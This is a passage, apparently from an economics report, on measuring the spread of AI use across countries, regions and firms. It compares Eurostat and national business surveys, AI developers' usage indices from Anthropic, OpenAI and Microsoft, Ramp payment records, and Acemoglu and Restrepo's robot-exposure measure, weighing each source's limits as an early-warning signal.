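The share of EU enterprises using AI was 7.7 percent in 2021, 8.1 percent in 2023, 13.5 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025). The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the 2025 rate was highest in Denmark (42 percent), Finland (37.8 percent) and Sweden (35 percent), and lowest in Romania (5.2 percent), Poland (8.4 percent) and Bulgaria (8.5 percent).

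Eurostat's figures for 2026 are due in December, but some national offices have already published theirs. In Denmark, the share of firms using AI rose from 42 to 59 percent. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points to 55 percent, and Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports a rise from 26 to 37 percent in Germany.

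In all three countries, the new rate is between 1.4 and 1.5 times the old one. If every country's rate grew by a factor of 1.4, the variance across countries would almost double, even though AI had spread at the same proportional pace everywhere. Taking the logarithm of each rate first would avoid this false signal, because equal proportional growth leaves the variance of the logarithms unchanged. But this only works while rates are well below 100 percent. Two more increases of the same proportion as its latest would take Denmark's rate to roughly 100 percent. In the Finnish industry that uses AI most, which includes publishing and IT services, 96 percent of enterprises already use it. As the leaders approach 100 percent and others catch up, the variance will shrink, regardless of what firms are delegating to AI.

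Much of the gap between countries comes from lasting differences. The *GeoTech Tech Uptake Tracker* (2026), from the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC, relates the gap to digital infrastructure, skills, the mix of industries and the mix of firm sizes. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* gives adoption rates of about 55 percent for large firms and 17 percent for small ones. An analyst looking for slow recovery would need to remove such differences by comparing each country with its own normal level. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) does something similar with the data for 2021 to 2025, using a fixed-effects regression to remove whatever is constant about each unit. It finds that labour productivity is higher where AI adoption is higher, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. Four waves of data can support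 an average relationship like this one, but they are a weak basis for estimating a country's normal level when its adoption rate has nearly quadrupled in three years, as Denmark's has since 2023.

GLOBSEC also points out that the figures do not separate AI that firms run on their own computers from AI they reach through the cloud. This matters for early warning because a price rise or outage at one cloud provider could affect firms in many countries on the same day. Adoption rates in those countries would then move together even though none of the countries had influenced another.

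### Industries within countries

The EU's 27 countries are few units for a statistic such as skewness, but dividing each country by industry provides many more. DBnomics' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev. 2 activity*, a copy of Eurostat's table, lists 50 industry groupings and 36 countries and country groups, but many of the groupings overlap, and some of the most detailed exist only for the EU as a whole. Eurostat requires every country to provide a breakdown that includes 14 groups that do not overlap, such as construction, or transport and storage. That gives 378 country-industry units in the EU, minus any that a statistical office withholds to protect a firm's confidentiality.

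National quality reports show how precise such figures are. The Regional Statistical Office in Szczecin (2025) reports that it sent questionnaires to 19,996 firms for Poland's 2024 survey and that 68.2 percent returned them. Firms must respond by law, and the office sends five automatic reminders. It includes every firm with 250 or more employees and samples a larger share of firms in small groups than in large ones, to make the figures for small groups more precise.

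The standard error should be at most 2 percentage points for the Polish total and 5 for an industry. An error of 5 points would make a figure nearly useless in a country where 8 percent of firms use AI, but the typical error is much smaller. The 13,543 usable replies average about 970 per industry group, and a simple random sample of that size has a standard error of 0.9 points at 8 percent adoption. Smaller countries have larger errors. Ireland's statistics office surveyed about 4,000 firms in 2020. Even if all of them replied, an Irish industry with 20 percent adoption would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. An analyst who calculates the variance across all 378 units therefore needs to subtract a different amount of sampling error for each country.

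The industry data also have a break in 2026. Statistics Finland introduced a new industrial classification with its November release and started a new table for it. The classification is Finland's version of a revised European one, so other countries will have to make the same change. When a business activity moves from one industry group to another, both groups' adoption rates can change even if no firm does anything differently.

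### How to find breaks and reach firms' records

When Eurostat improves a question, it ends the old series and starts another under a new indicator code, which makes deliberate changes easy to spot. Notes to the data record smaller national differences in translation or question order. Each national quality report has a section on comparability over time, where the statistical office should describe any break in the series, and an annex on where its questions differ from Eurostat's model questionnaire.

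These reports include only what an office notices and chooses to mention. For 2024, the Szczecin office reported no problems with comparability over time. It also wrote that "measurement error does not exist", which cannot be literally true of a survey in which managers decide whether their software counts as AI. An analyst should therefore look for flags and also compare the questionnaires.

Eurostat holds no firm-level records because national offices send it only totals for groups of firms. Researchers who want to follow individual firms have to apply to each office. The Szczecin office may grant access to anonymised data on request. It surveys every large Polish firm each year, so those that reply form a yearly panel. The CSO also includes some companies every year but rotates the smaller ones to reduce their workload. European records are therefore most promising for large firms, which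 are scarce in BTOS. However, even a firm that answered every time would have at most five sets of answers, a year or more apart.

### Regions, where countries choose to report them

Eurostat's regional figures are for NUTS 2 regions. There are 244 of these (Eurostat, 2025), and most have between 800,000 and 3 million inhabitants. Eurostat stopped collecting this survey's results by region after 2010 and resumed in 2023, but only from countries that volunteer. Eurostat's *Artificial Intelligence By NACE Rev. 2 Activity And NUTS 2 Region* had data for only 2023 and 2024 when it was updated in April 2025.

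The number of usable regions is therefore well short of 244. Poland, which has 17, sends no regional figures, which leaves fewer than 230, and each further country that stays out lowers the number. The Szczecin office says it receives requests every year for more regional detail but cannot meet them because of the cost of changing the sample. Since countries can join or leave from one year to the next, an analyst should use only the regions with figures in every wave. Even if all the volunteers had also reported in 2025 and 2026, each region would have only four readings.

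*Mind the Gap*, by Buarque, Casas and colleagues, summarises a study of European regions that combines Eurostat's adoption figures with patents, workers' own reports of using AI and two measures of exposure to AI. Exposure and workers' use are widespread, while adoption by firms is concentrated in a few high-income areas. Regions with higher income per person score higher on all six of the study's indicators. This makes spatial correlation harder to use as a warning, because neighbouring regions often have similar incomes and so would have similar adoption rates even if firms in one region paid no attention to firms in the next.

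Head office locations may also distort the regional pattern. Oxford Economics' *The north south regional divide in AI adoption* finds early evidence that AI use in major city regions exceeds the national average, and attributes part of this to the industries there. But the survey's unit is the enterprise, not the workplace. If a statistical office assigns each firm to the region of its head office, a supermarket chain that uses AI and is run from Madrid raises only Madrid's figure, even if it has shops in other regions. The Census Bureau avoids this problem by leaving firms that operate in more than one state out of its state figures.

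### Britain, Canada and panels of executives

The UK, which is outside the EU, runs its own survey of AI adoption. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses between January and April 2026. It puts adoption at 32 percent, up from 16 percent in the first wave a year earlier. The sample is large enough to estimate the national rate, with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points if it were a simple random sample. On the same assumption, an even split among the UK's 12 regions would give each about 290 interviews and a standard error of about 2.7 points. Interviewers also ask what share of staff use AI, how often they use it and whether people check its output, but two waves are too few to establish a trend in those answers.

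Statistics Canada's business survey is quarterly, about as often as BTOS returns to the same firms. *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (Friesen, 2026), a news report rather than a Statistics Canada publication, describes the round published around the start of September 2026 as the final one. In that round, 52.7 percent of businesses had no plans to use AI, while planned use had more than doubled since 2024. If the survey has ended, researchers have lost one of the few official sources frequent enough to show a recovery that takes months.

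Central banks have instead questioned senior executives. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with the central banks of the United States, Britain and Germany and with an Australian university to ask nearly 6,000 executives the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Executives should know their firms well, and a bank that keeps in touch with the same ones could ask them again. However, the American survey had included the AI questions only once by the end of 2025.

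The other answers suggest that many firms can adopt AI while delegating very little work to it. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than 90 percent reported no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent reported no effect on productivity. Firms that had handed over much of their work to AI would presumably have noticed a change in employment or productivity.

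### Why surveys of one economy disagree

Yotzov and colleagues write that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three American surveys from the end of 2025 whose adoption rates range from 18 to 78 percent.

| Survey | Who answers | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
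| BTOS | Businesses of all sizes | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Share of workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Share of workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Share of workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

Estimates of AI adoption disagree partly because they are calculated differently, so several different rates can be correct for the same economy. In a hypothetical economy, nine firms have 10 workers each and use no AI, while a tenth firm has 910 workers, 300 of whom use it. The adoption rate is 10 percent if every firm counts equally. If firms are weighted by employment, it is 91 percent, because 910 of the 1,000 workers are at the firm that uses AI. A survey of all the workers would find that 30 percent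 use it.

Firms with 250 or more employees supplied 27.4 percent of the answers in the Survey of Business Uncertainty and 2.2 percent in BTOS. These firms are overrepresented in BTOS relative to their 0.9 percent share of all firms, but each wave still includes only about 440 of them.

Differences in samples and units of analysis, which Allen considers the most likely main cause of the disagreement, seem unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between BTOS and the executives' survey. When Bonney and colleagues weighted BTOS answers by employment, adoption rose from 18 to 32 percent, closing only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys. Most of the remaining 46 points must have other causes, such as who answers and what respondents think of when they read the question.

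A BTOS form may reach someone who does not know what software colleagues use. In the last four BTOS waves of 2025, 10 to 11 percent of respondents chose "do not know". The 13.9 percent reported under the "Super Intelligence" wording is a rise of about three points in a year. Even if all the firms that answered "do not know" used AI, the BTOS rate would be only about 29 percent. Employees' undisclosed use of AI could widen the gap between worker and firm surveys, but Allen doubts that it still matters much, given how many executives already report using AI.

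Executives may also overstate their firms' use of AI. Allen suggests that they now feel pressure to say they use it, whereas soon after ChatGPT appeared, security worries may have led people to under-report it. Such a shift is worse for early warning than a constant bias, because the measured rate would rise even if actual use stayed the same.

The measured adoption rate also depends on the period a survey covers and the amount of use it requires. In the survey of individuals, 40.7 percent of workers used generative AI for their job in November 2025, 35.2 percent had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it every day. The choice of threshold can therefore change the rate more than threefold. BTOS covers the past two weeks, so it misses a firm that last used AI a month ago. Payment records apply another threshold, because they count only firms that pay for AI.

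Wording can change some industries' figures more than others'. When the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, the reported rate rose by 159 percent in manufacturing and by 47 percent in professional services. Wording also affects comparisons between European surveys. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* cites a Eurobarometer survey, published in October 2026, in which 42 percent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies reported using "artificial intelligence or algorithmic management". Eurostat's rate for all firms with at least 10 people was 20 percent a year earlier. Growth explains some of the difference, but the Eurobarometer question also covers software that manages staff, which many firms may not think of as AI.

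These disagreements limit how far the comparison can extend beyond Europe. The three American surveys differ by 60 percentage points, while Eurostat's national rates for 2025 differ by 37 points across the EU. Adding the United States, Britain and Canada, each with a rate from its own survey, would introduce differences in method as large as the differences in adoption. Such a comparison needs a survey that uses the same questions in every country. The executives' survey does this, but it covers only four countries.

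## What do AI developers' usage records and payment records provide?

AI developers and payment companies have systems that log every conversation or purchase, so they don't rely on a manager to fill in a form and decide what counts as AI, as business surveys do. Some of these companies now publish summaries within weeks. However, each summary covers only one company's customers, and the company decides what to include and whether to keep publishing it.

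### From a conversation to a published table

Since early 2025, Anthropic has published data on how people use its AI system, Claude, as the Anthropic Economic Index. The third report, in September 2025, was the first to break use down by place, covering every US state and more than 150 countries.

A single conversation illustrates how Anthropic compiles the Index. Suppose Tarn Freight, the hypothetical haulage broker, has its office in Ohio and its chatbot is Claude. On 6 February 2026, a clerk asks Claude to draft an apology for a late delivery.

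The conversation must first be sampled. For that release, Anthropic (2026) drew a million conversations from 5 to 12 February. Some came from Claude.ai, its consumer website, and others from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. If the clerk had written the email on 20 February, the conversation could not have been selected.

Anthropic anonymises the transcript, and Claude then classifies it. One classification matches the conversation to a task in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the tasks they involve. The clerk's email might match a task that customer service representatives do. For the January 2026 release, Anthropic (2026) added questions for Claude to answer about each transcript, such as whether the conversation was for work, study or personal purposes, and whether Claude succeeded. In *aieconindex*, a software package for downloading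 the data, Coverdale (2026) traces the approach to Handa and colleagues (2025) and to Clio, a privacy-preserving analysis system that Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024.

Anthropic works out the clerk's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. It converts locations into standard codes for countries and the regions within them, according to its *Data Documentation* (2026) for the January release. The clerk's conversation adds one to the count for Ohio and one to the count for its task. If a category has too few conversations, Anthropic moves them into a group labelled "not classified" to protect people's privacy.

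Anthropic published the February tables on 24 March, 40 days after the sample week ended, and anyone can download them. The tables include the clerk's email among the conversations from Ohio but don't link it to Tarn, so the Index can support comparisons between places but not between firms.

### The usage index and the places it covers

Large places have more conversations simply because they have more people. Anthropic adjusts for this with the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI):

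AUI = the place's share of Claude use ÷ the place's share of the working-age population

For a country, both shares are of the world total, and for an American state they are of the US total. In the September 2025 report, the District of Columbia had the highest AUI in the United States, at 3.82. It has about 0.22 percent of US working-age residents, so it must have accounted for about 0.85 percent of US Claude use, compared with the 0.22 percent that an AUI of 1 would imply.

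The AUI compares shares, so it doesn't measure how much people use Claude overall. If use doubled everywhere, every AUI would stay the same. The conversation counts in the tables don't measure overall use either, because they come from a sample whose size Anthropic chooses.

Growth in one place's use also lowers the AUI of every other place. The United States accounted for 21.6 percent of global use in that report. If American use rose by 10 percent and use elsewhere didn't change, the AUI of every other country would fall by about 2 percent, which an analyst might mistake for a shock to all those countries at once. This equal proportional fall doesn't change the variance of the logged AUI among those countries.

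Lasting differences in income matter more. Across countries, a 1 percent higher GDP per person was associated with a 0.7 percent higher AUI. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would have an AUI about 60 percent higher. As with Europe's regions, neighbouring countries have similar incomes, which creates some spatial correlation from the start.

The smallest places have too few conversations for a useful estimate. In the January release, Anthropic's enriched tables, which add outside data such as population, include only countries with at least 200 conversations and regions with at least 100. The September 2025 documentation, reposted by the data site Baselight, gives the same minimum for countries and a minimum of 100 for US states. Anthropic applies these minimums only when it enriches the tables, so the raw files still contain the smaller places.

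The January documentation does not give the number of places that remain, but a rough calculation suggests which ones drop out. The minimum of 200 conversations for a country is 0.02 percent of a sample of a million Claude.ai conversations. A country with an AUI of 1 would need about a million working-age people to reach that, and a country with an AUI of 0.1 would need about ten million. The minimum therefore removes small countries and poor ones. All the US states probably remain. If 21.6 percent of the million conversations were American, a state would need 100 out of 216,000, and even Wyoming, which has the smallest population, would reach that unless its AUI were below about 0.3.

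Dropping low-use countries cuts off the lower end of the distribution, which reduces the variance and changes the skewness. The list of countries can also change between releases, because a country whose use grows more slowly than the world's will supply fewer conversations to a sample of the same size. As with the BTOS cells, an analyst should use only the places that qualify in every release.

Estimates for places just above the minimum are still imprecise. With 100 conversations, the standard error is about 10 percent of the AUI if every conversation comes from a different person. It will be larger in practice because some people have many conversations in a week.

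### From sample weeks to continuous sampling

Anthropic has published figures by place in four releases.

| Release | Period sampled | Products | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4–11 August 2025 | Claude.ai and API | Countries and US states |
| January 2026 | 13–20 November 2025 | Claude.ai (Free and Pro plans) and API | Countries and regions worldwide |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | Claude.ai and API | Countries and, at a minimum, US states |
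| June 2026 | April and May 2026 | Chat and Cowork combined, and API | Countries and regions worldwide |

The first three samples cover three weeks of a 27-week period, and a single week can be unusual for reasons unrelated to any lasting change in AI use. Coursework fell from 19 percent of Claude.ai conversations in the November sample to 12 percent in the February one, and Anthropic attributes part of the fall to students' winter breaks in some countries. Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, around the time of the February sample, so some of that week's use may have come from people trying it out.

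Since April 2026, Anthropic has instead sampled conversations every day, so it can measure how much use varies with the calendar. The share of personal conversations rose from around 35 percent on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the deadline for American tax returns, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. A one-week sample that included the deadline would have shown a surge in tax work that lasted only days.

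The published tables give monthly totals, which smooth out the effects of weekends and single deadlines but not those of school terms or summer holidays. To remove these seasonal effects, an analyst needs data for the same month in several years, and the tables don't yet cover any calendar month more than once.

The switch also interrupts the series. Between the February and April figures, Anthropic changed how it samples and began including Cowork, a product that carries out longer tasks for the user, in the chat figures. A state whose AUI changed between those dates may just have more Cowork users. Each place has five readings, and only the last two, April and May, come from the same method.

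Anthropic had released no further data by mid-November 2026, when its dashboard still listed 26 June as its last update. The newest public figures were then more than five months old. Anthropic may well have sampled conversations every day during that time, but a warning system outside the company can only use what Anthropic publishes.

### Whose conversations, and from where

A falling AUI might mean that people in a state are using less AI, or that they have moved to ChatGPT. Figures from the payments company Ramp suggest that switching is easy. In September 2026, 43.8 percent of the American businesses on its platform paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Only 55.9 percent paid for any AI, so at least 28 percent must have paid both. Among customers who use Ramp to track their AI bills, Anthropic's share of spending on tokens, the units of text by which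 developers charge, rose from 51.3 to 60.5 percent in four weeks that autumn. OpenAI's share fell by almost as much. Either company's records alone would have shown a large shock, while total spending on tokens rose by 8.9 percent.

Claude's users also differ from the wider workforce. People in computing or mathematics jobs make up about 30 percent of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 user survey and a similar share of Claude use, but 4 percent of American employees. The AUI for a state with few programmers may provide little information about how its other workers use AI.

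A connection's location can differ from the user's. If Tarn started sending its internet traffic through a company network in Virginia, its clerks' conversations would be counted in Virginia instead of Ohio from that day. One broker wouldn't noticeably change either state's count, but large employers making the same change might.

Changes in products are a more serious problem because the data by place exclude the kind of use that matters most for delegation. The January documentation gives API figures only for the world as a whole. When Tarn's manager lets an AI system quote prices to customers, that system would most likely reach Claude through the API, so Ohio's figures would include the clerks' emails but not the pricing. Use through the API is also much more automated than use on the website, as a later section explains. The API sample contains only requests that go directly to Anthropic,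 so it misses firms that reach Claude through another company's cloud service.

Work can also move from the part of the data that has locations to the part that doesn't. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 percent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 percent in the API, partly because programmers were moving to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Coding tasks are especially common in California, so its AUI could fall as programmers there hand more of their work to Claude Code. This might explain some of the convergence between states that Anthropic has reported. Usage at ordinary firms could also drop out of the location data. Under the January release's definition, if Tarn moved its clerks from Free or Pro accounts to a company plan, their conversations would disappear from Ohio's count.

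Anthropic uses Claude to classify which task a conversation involved and whether it succeeded, and updates Claude every few months. If a new version classifies emails differently, the recorded mix of tasks will change in every state at once, even though people are doing the same things. Anthropic could check for this by running the old and new versions on the same transcripts. The AUI is unaffected because it requires only a count of conversations and their locations.

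The number of conversations can fall even as people delegate more work to AI. A request for a recipe and a day's work handed over in one Cowork session each count as one conversation, so the number falls if people replace many short exchanges with a few long tasks.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft estimate use per person

OpenAI's data set comes from a larger user base and covers a longer period. *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026), updated on 26 October, draws on a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves, and excludes enterprise accounts and the coding product Codex. OpenAI publishes separate figures for organisations, by industry and business function. Anyone may reuse the individual data if they credit the source (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Download data and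 methodology*).

OpenAI estimates use per person by dividing a country's messages by the World Bank's estimate of its 2023 population, and a US state's messages by the Census Bureau's estimate for the same year. According to its February 2026 data dictionary, it publishes only each place's rank, with 1 for the most messages per person. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* compares these ranks for 144 countries between the first and second quarters of 2026. The US figures run from the first quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026.

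Ranks are useless for two of the three main cross-sectional indicators, variance and skewness. If 144 countries hold the ranks 1 to 144, the variance of those ranks is always about 1,728 ((144² − 1)/12) and their skewness is always zero, even if the countries with the heaviest use pull far ahead of the rest.

Analysts can still measure spatial correlation by checking whether neighbouring countries have similar ranks. They can also track how quickly a country regains its old rank after a fall. However, ranks exaggerate small changes where many countries have similar levels of use, so a country could drop ten places because of a trivial decline.

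OpenAI (2026) also protects privacy by suppressing results for small groups and adding a calibrated amount of random noise to its statistics. The noise should hardly matter for a country with millions of users, but for one with few users it acts like sampling error and can change the rankings.

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the reporting period, rather than the number of messages they sent. Microsoft starts with telemetry, the usage data its software sends back, and adjusts for differences between countries in operating systems and devices, internet access and population.

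As a simplified example of these adjustments, suppose that 20 percent of a country's Windows users use an AI product and 80 percent of its people are online. If people who go online on other devices use it at the same rate, the estimate is 16 percent of the population. That assumption could be badly wrong where most young people go online only by phone. Revisions to the figures on device ownership will also change the estimate of AI use.

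Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 percent. The United Arab Emirates leads with 70.1 percent, followed by Singapore with 63.4 percent. The United States ranks 21st, with 31.3 percent.

Microsoft's figure for the United States looks low. In the survey of individuals that Allen compares with BTOS, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. Roughly 70 percent of Americans aged 15 to 64 have a job, so these workers would make up about 29 percent of the age group. Microsoft's figure is only two or three percentage points higher, though it should also include students, people without a job and workers who use AI only at home. Either the survey overstates use or Microsoft's method misses much of it.

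Microsoft's figures have an advantage over the AUI and OpenAI's ranks because they are levels. They can rise everywhere at once, and an analyst can calculate their variance and skewness. However, Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes the estimates for the second half of 2025, notes that the figures for some countries are regional averages because those countries lack enough data. Coverage is also limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

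Giving neighbouring countries the same average makes them look more alike than they are. This raises spatial correlation and lowers variance, so anyone using the data for early warning should first remove the countries with filled-in values. If Microsoft later replaces some of the averages with real estimates, spatial correlation will tend to fall and variance to rise, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

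The rankings from different companies do not agree closely. Singapore came second in both Microsoft's estimates and Anthropic's September 2025 index, but the United Arab Emirates, which leads Microsoft's list, was not in Anthropic's top five. The rankings use different dates and measures, and a country's rank can depend on whether the measure counts how many people use AI or how much they use it. Even so, a change in variance that appeared in only one company's data would be weak evidence of a change across a whole society.

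### What a payment shows

Ramp supplies American businesses with corporate cards and software for paying bills. Its Ramp AI Index is the share of its customers that paid for an AI product or service in a given month, and it covers more than 85,000 businesses. Ramp's software identifies these payments from merchant names and individual items on receipts and bills. The share was 55.9 percent in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier. Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that it rose to 56.8 percent in October.

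The October figure came out on 11 November, so the index is published nearly as quickly as BTOS. Each month it also covers far more businesses than the roughly 19,500 that answer a BTOS wave, and the businesses in the index stay largely the same from month to month.

Payment records miss free tools and employees' personal accounts, as Ramp acknowledges. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, notes that they also miss AI features built into other software. If Tarn's accounting package started checking invoices with AI at no extra charge, the index would not change.

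Payment dates can also misrepresent when a firm uses AI. Under the published definition, a firm that buys a year's subscription in January counts as an adopter in January but not in February, unless it pays for another AI product. If it renews a year later, it would appear to have stopped using AI and then started again. Automatic renewals have the opposite effect, because a firm that has stopped using AI still counts as an adopter until it cancels its subscription.

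Payment records also show how much firms spend on AI. Among firms that paid for AI in September, the median spent $15.70 per employee per month, while the typical firm in the top 1 percent spent $9,567.53, about 600 times as much. A yes-or-no question puts both firms in the same category. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Because spending is so concentrated, a few firms would determine its skewness from month to month, and an analyst would do better to use the logarithm of spending.

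Tarn would count as an adopter throughout, but the amount it spent would show its experiment with pricing. Tarn would be charged for every price its system quoted through an API, so its spending would jump in April and drop back in July. None of the surveys covered so far would have recorded the experiment as clearly.

Spending also depends on prices, which are falling fast. Ramp compared a week in late October 2026 with one four weeks earlier and found that customers used 37.1 percent more tokens but spent only 8.9 percent more, so the average price per token fell by about a fifth. If Tarn's bill fell by a fifth that month, it might have used just as much AI as before. Token counts avoid this problem, but Ramp has them only for customers that use its product for managing AI bills.

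Bills can also show which departments of a firm use AI and when. Kharazian found that customer service and support departments accounted for 13.3 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8 percent in June. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) used the same kind of records to show that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends.

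### Who Ramp's customers are

Ramp describes its customers as faster-growing and keener on technology than the average American business, and its typical customer is larger than most American firms. Software start-ups make up less than 10 percent of its customers. The largest groups are in professional services, health care, software, manufacturing, construction and finance. When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) acknowledged that firms that choose its platform may be more likely to adopt AI anyway.

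Ramp publishes rates by sector and firm size so that researchers can apply their own weights. Reweighting corrects the mix of firms, but Ramp's rates are much higher than those from the Census Bureau's BTOS even within the same sector. In September 2026, 79.9 percent of information businesses and 73.7 percent of finance and insurance businesses on Ramp paid for AI. The BTOS rates for the same sectors were 39.7 and 33.9 percent in May. Half of small businesses on Ramp paid for AI, while 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50 employees told the Census Bureau they used it. The gaps would probably be wider if BTOS didn't also count free tools. Firms on Ramp differ from other firms of the same size and sector, and weighting by size and sector can't correct for that.

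This bias may not be constant, because Ramp's customer base has changed a lot. The index covered about 30,000 businesses in spring 2025. Suppose 50,000 existing customers had an adoption rate of 50 percent, and 35,000 new customers joined with a rate of 40 percent. The overall rate would fall to about 46 percent even though no firm had stopped paying for AI. An analyst looking for shocks would need figures for a fixed group of firms.

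*Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that a firm's investors are a better predictor of whether it uses AI than its sector is, and that AI spreads through these investor networks. A shared investor may therefore be a better way to define a firm's "neighbours" than a shared industry or postcode. The heaviest spenders, many of them technology and finance companies backed by venture capital, could also cut back together if funding became scarce, without having influenced each other.

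### Whether outsiders can see individual firms

Almost all of Ramp's public data are averages over many firms. FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, carries 14 of Ramp's adoption series: one overall, three by firm size, seven by industry and three by AI company. Seven industries are too few for skewness or spatial correlation to mean much, and there is no breakdown by place. The monthly series go back to early 2023 and have around 45 readings, which is a lot for AI data but far fewer than the 730 in one of Boulton and colleagues' windows.

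Ramp does not license its data, and Kharazian writes that it turns down hedge funds that ask to buy it, but some researchers have worked with records of individual firms. Economists at Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs matched AI spending to headcount at more than 21,000 firms. They found that headcount at heavy spenders had grown about 10 percent two years after adoption, while light spenders showed no clear change. The growth took 6 to 12 months to appear, so a firm's response to AI may be slow even when its payments are easy to track monthly. Two economists from outside the company, Germán Reyes and Joaquín Serrano, will use Ramp's records of more than 25,000 businesses, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Employment Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

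Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a more restrictive arrangement, piloted with three outside research groups. The groups designed their own studies, and Anthropic collected the data and gave them aggregate results to analyse. A group could ask for weekly AUI figures for a fixed set of states this way, which the public tables don't include, but Anthropic would have to agree to run the study.

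Payment records are the best source for following the same firm over time. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracks each firm's spending on AI developers and on online marketplaces for hired labour from 2021 to 2025. It finds that firms that had relied most on those marketplaces were more likely to replace that labour with AI. Five years of monthly totals would provide up to 60 readings per firm, compared with four or five from BTOS, although few firms paid for generative AI before 2023.

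## What do measures of automation exposure in commuting zones provide?

AI developers publish figures for the United States only down to the state level. Labour economists often work with smaller areas called commuting zones, groups of counties within which most residents both live and work. They rarely have records of how much each zone uses a new technology, so they estimate each zone's exposure from the kinds of work people do there. This gives a score for every zone, however small. But the score changes over time almost entirely because of national changes, so it is a poor warning signal.

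### How Acemoglu and Restrepo measured exposure to robots

The standard example is *Robots and Jobs*, by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), which estimates how industrial robots affected local employment and wages in the United States. They had no data on how many robots each zone used. But the International Federation of Robotics counts robots by country and industry, and the census records how many people in each zone work in each industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo combined the two:

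exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's employment × industry's adjusted growth in robots)

The adjustment is there because a growing industry buys more machines even if it automates nothing new:

adjusted growth = rise in robots per thousand workers − (growth in output × robots per thousand workers at the start)

They used the number of workers in 1990 throughout, so an industry that laid people off would not appear to have gained robots.

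Suppose an economy has only two industries. Carmakers go from 4 robots per thousand workers to 18 while their output grows by 50 percent, so their adjusted growth is 14 − (0.5 × 4) = 12. Food processors go from 1 to 3.5 while their output also grows by 50 percent, so their adjusted growth is 2.5 − (0.5 × 1) = 2.

| | Car making | Food processing | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted growth in robots | 12 | 2 | |
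| Zone A, share of employment | 30% | 70% | (0.3 × 12) + (0.7 × 2) = 5 |
| Zone B, share of employment | 10% | 90% | (0.1 × 12) + (0.9 × 2) = 3 |

Zone A is more exposed because it has more car workers. The number of robots its own factories installed does not enter the calculation.

In the main version of the measure, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the growth in robots in five European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics. They did not use American growth because whatever led American firms to buy robots might also have affected jobs directly. For example, if carmakers bought robots because of a wage dispute with their unions, the dispute itself might have changed employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo also used each zone's employment shares from 1970, long before the robots arrived.

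The measure covers the 722 commuting zones of the contiguous United States and uses data on 19 industries. Between 1993 and 2007, exposure rose by less than 0.7 robots per thousand workers in many zones, and by 5 to 10 in parts of Texas and the old industrial region around the Great Lakes.

Employment and wages did worse in the more exposed zones. Over the period, the United States gained about one robot per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent in the average zone, compared with a zone with no exposure. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Their national estimates are smaller, at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42 percent, or about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, because robots also make goods cheaper for people in other zones. The more exposed zones had not followed different trends between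 1970 and 1990, which supports the view that robots were the cause.

These findings are about robots, so they don't show what AI will do to jobs. The study does give some reason to trust the method, since exposed zones also had more companies that specialize in installing and programming robots.

### From industries to occupations

Robots are concentrated in a few industries, with carmakers using 38 percent of them. Generative AI can help with office work in almost any industry, so most measures of AI exposure are based on occupations. They average ratings of how much of each occupation's work AI could do, weighted by the occupation's share of local employment.

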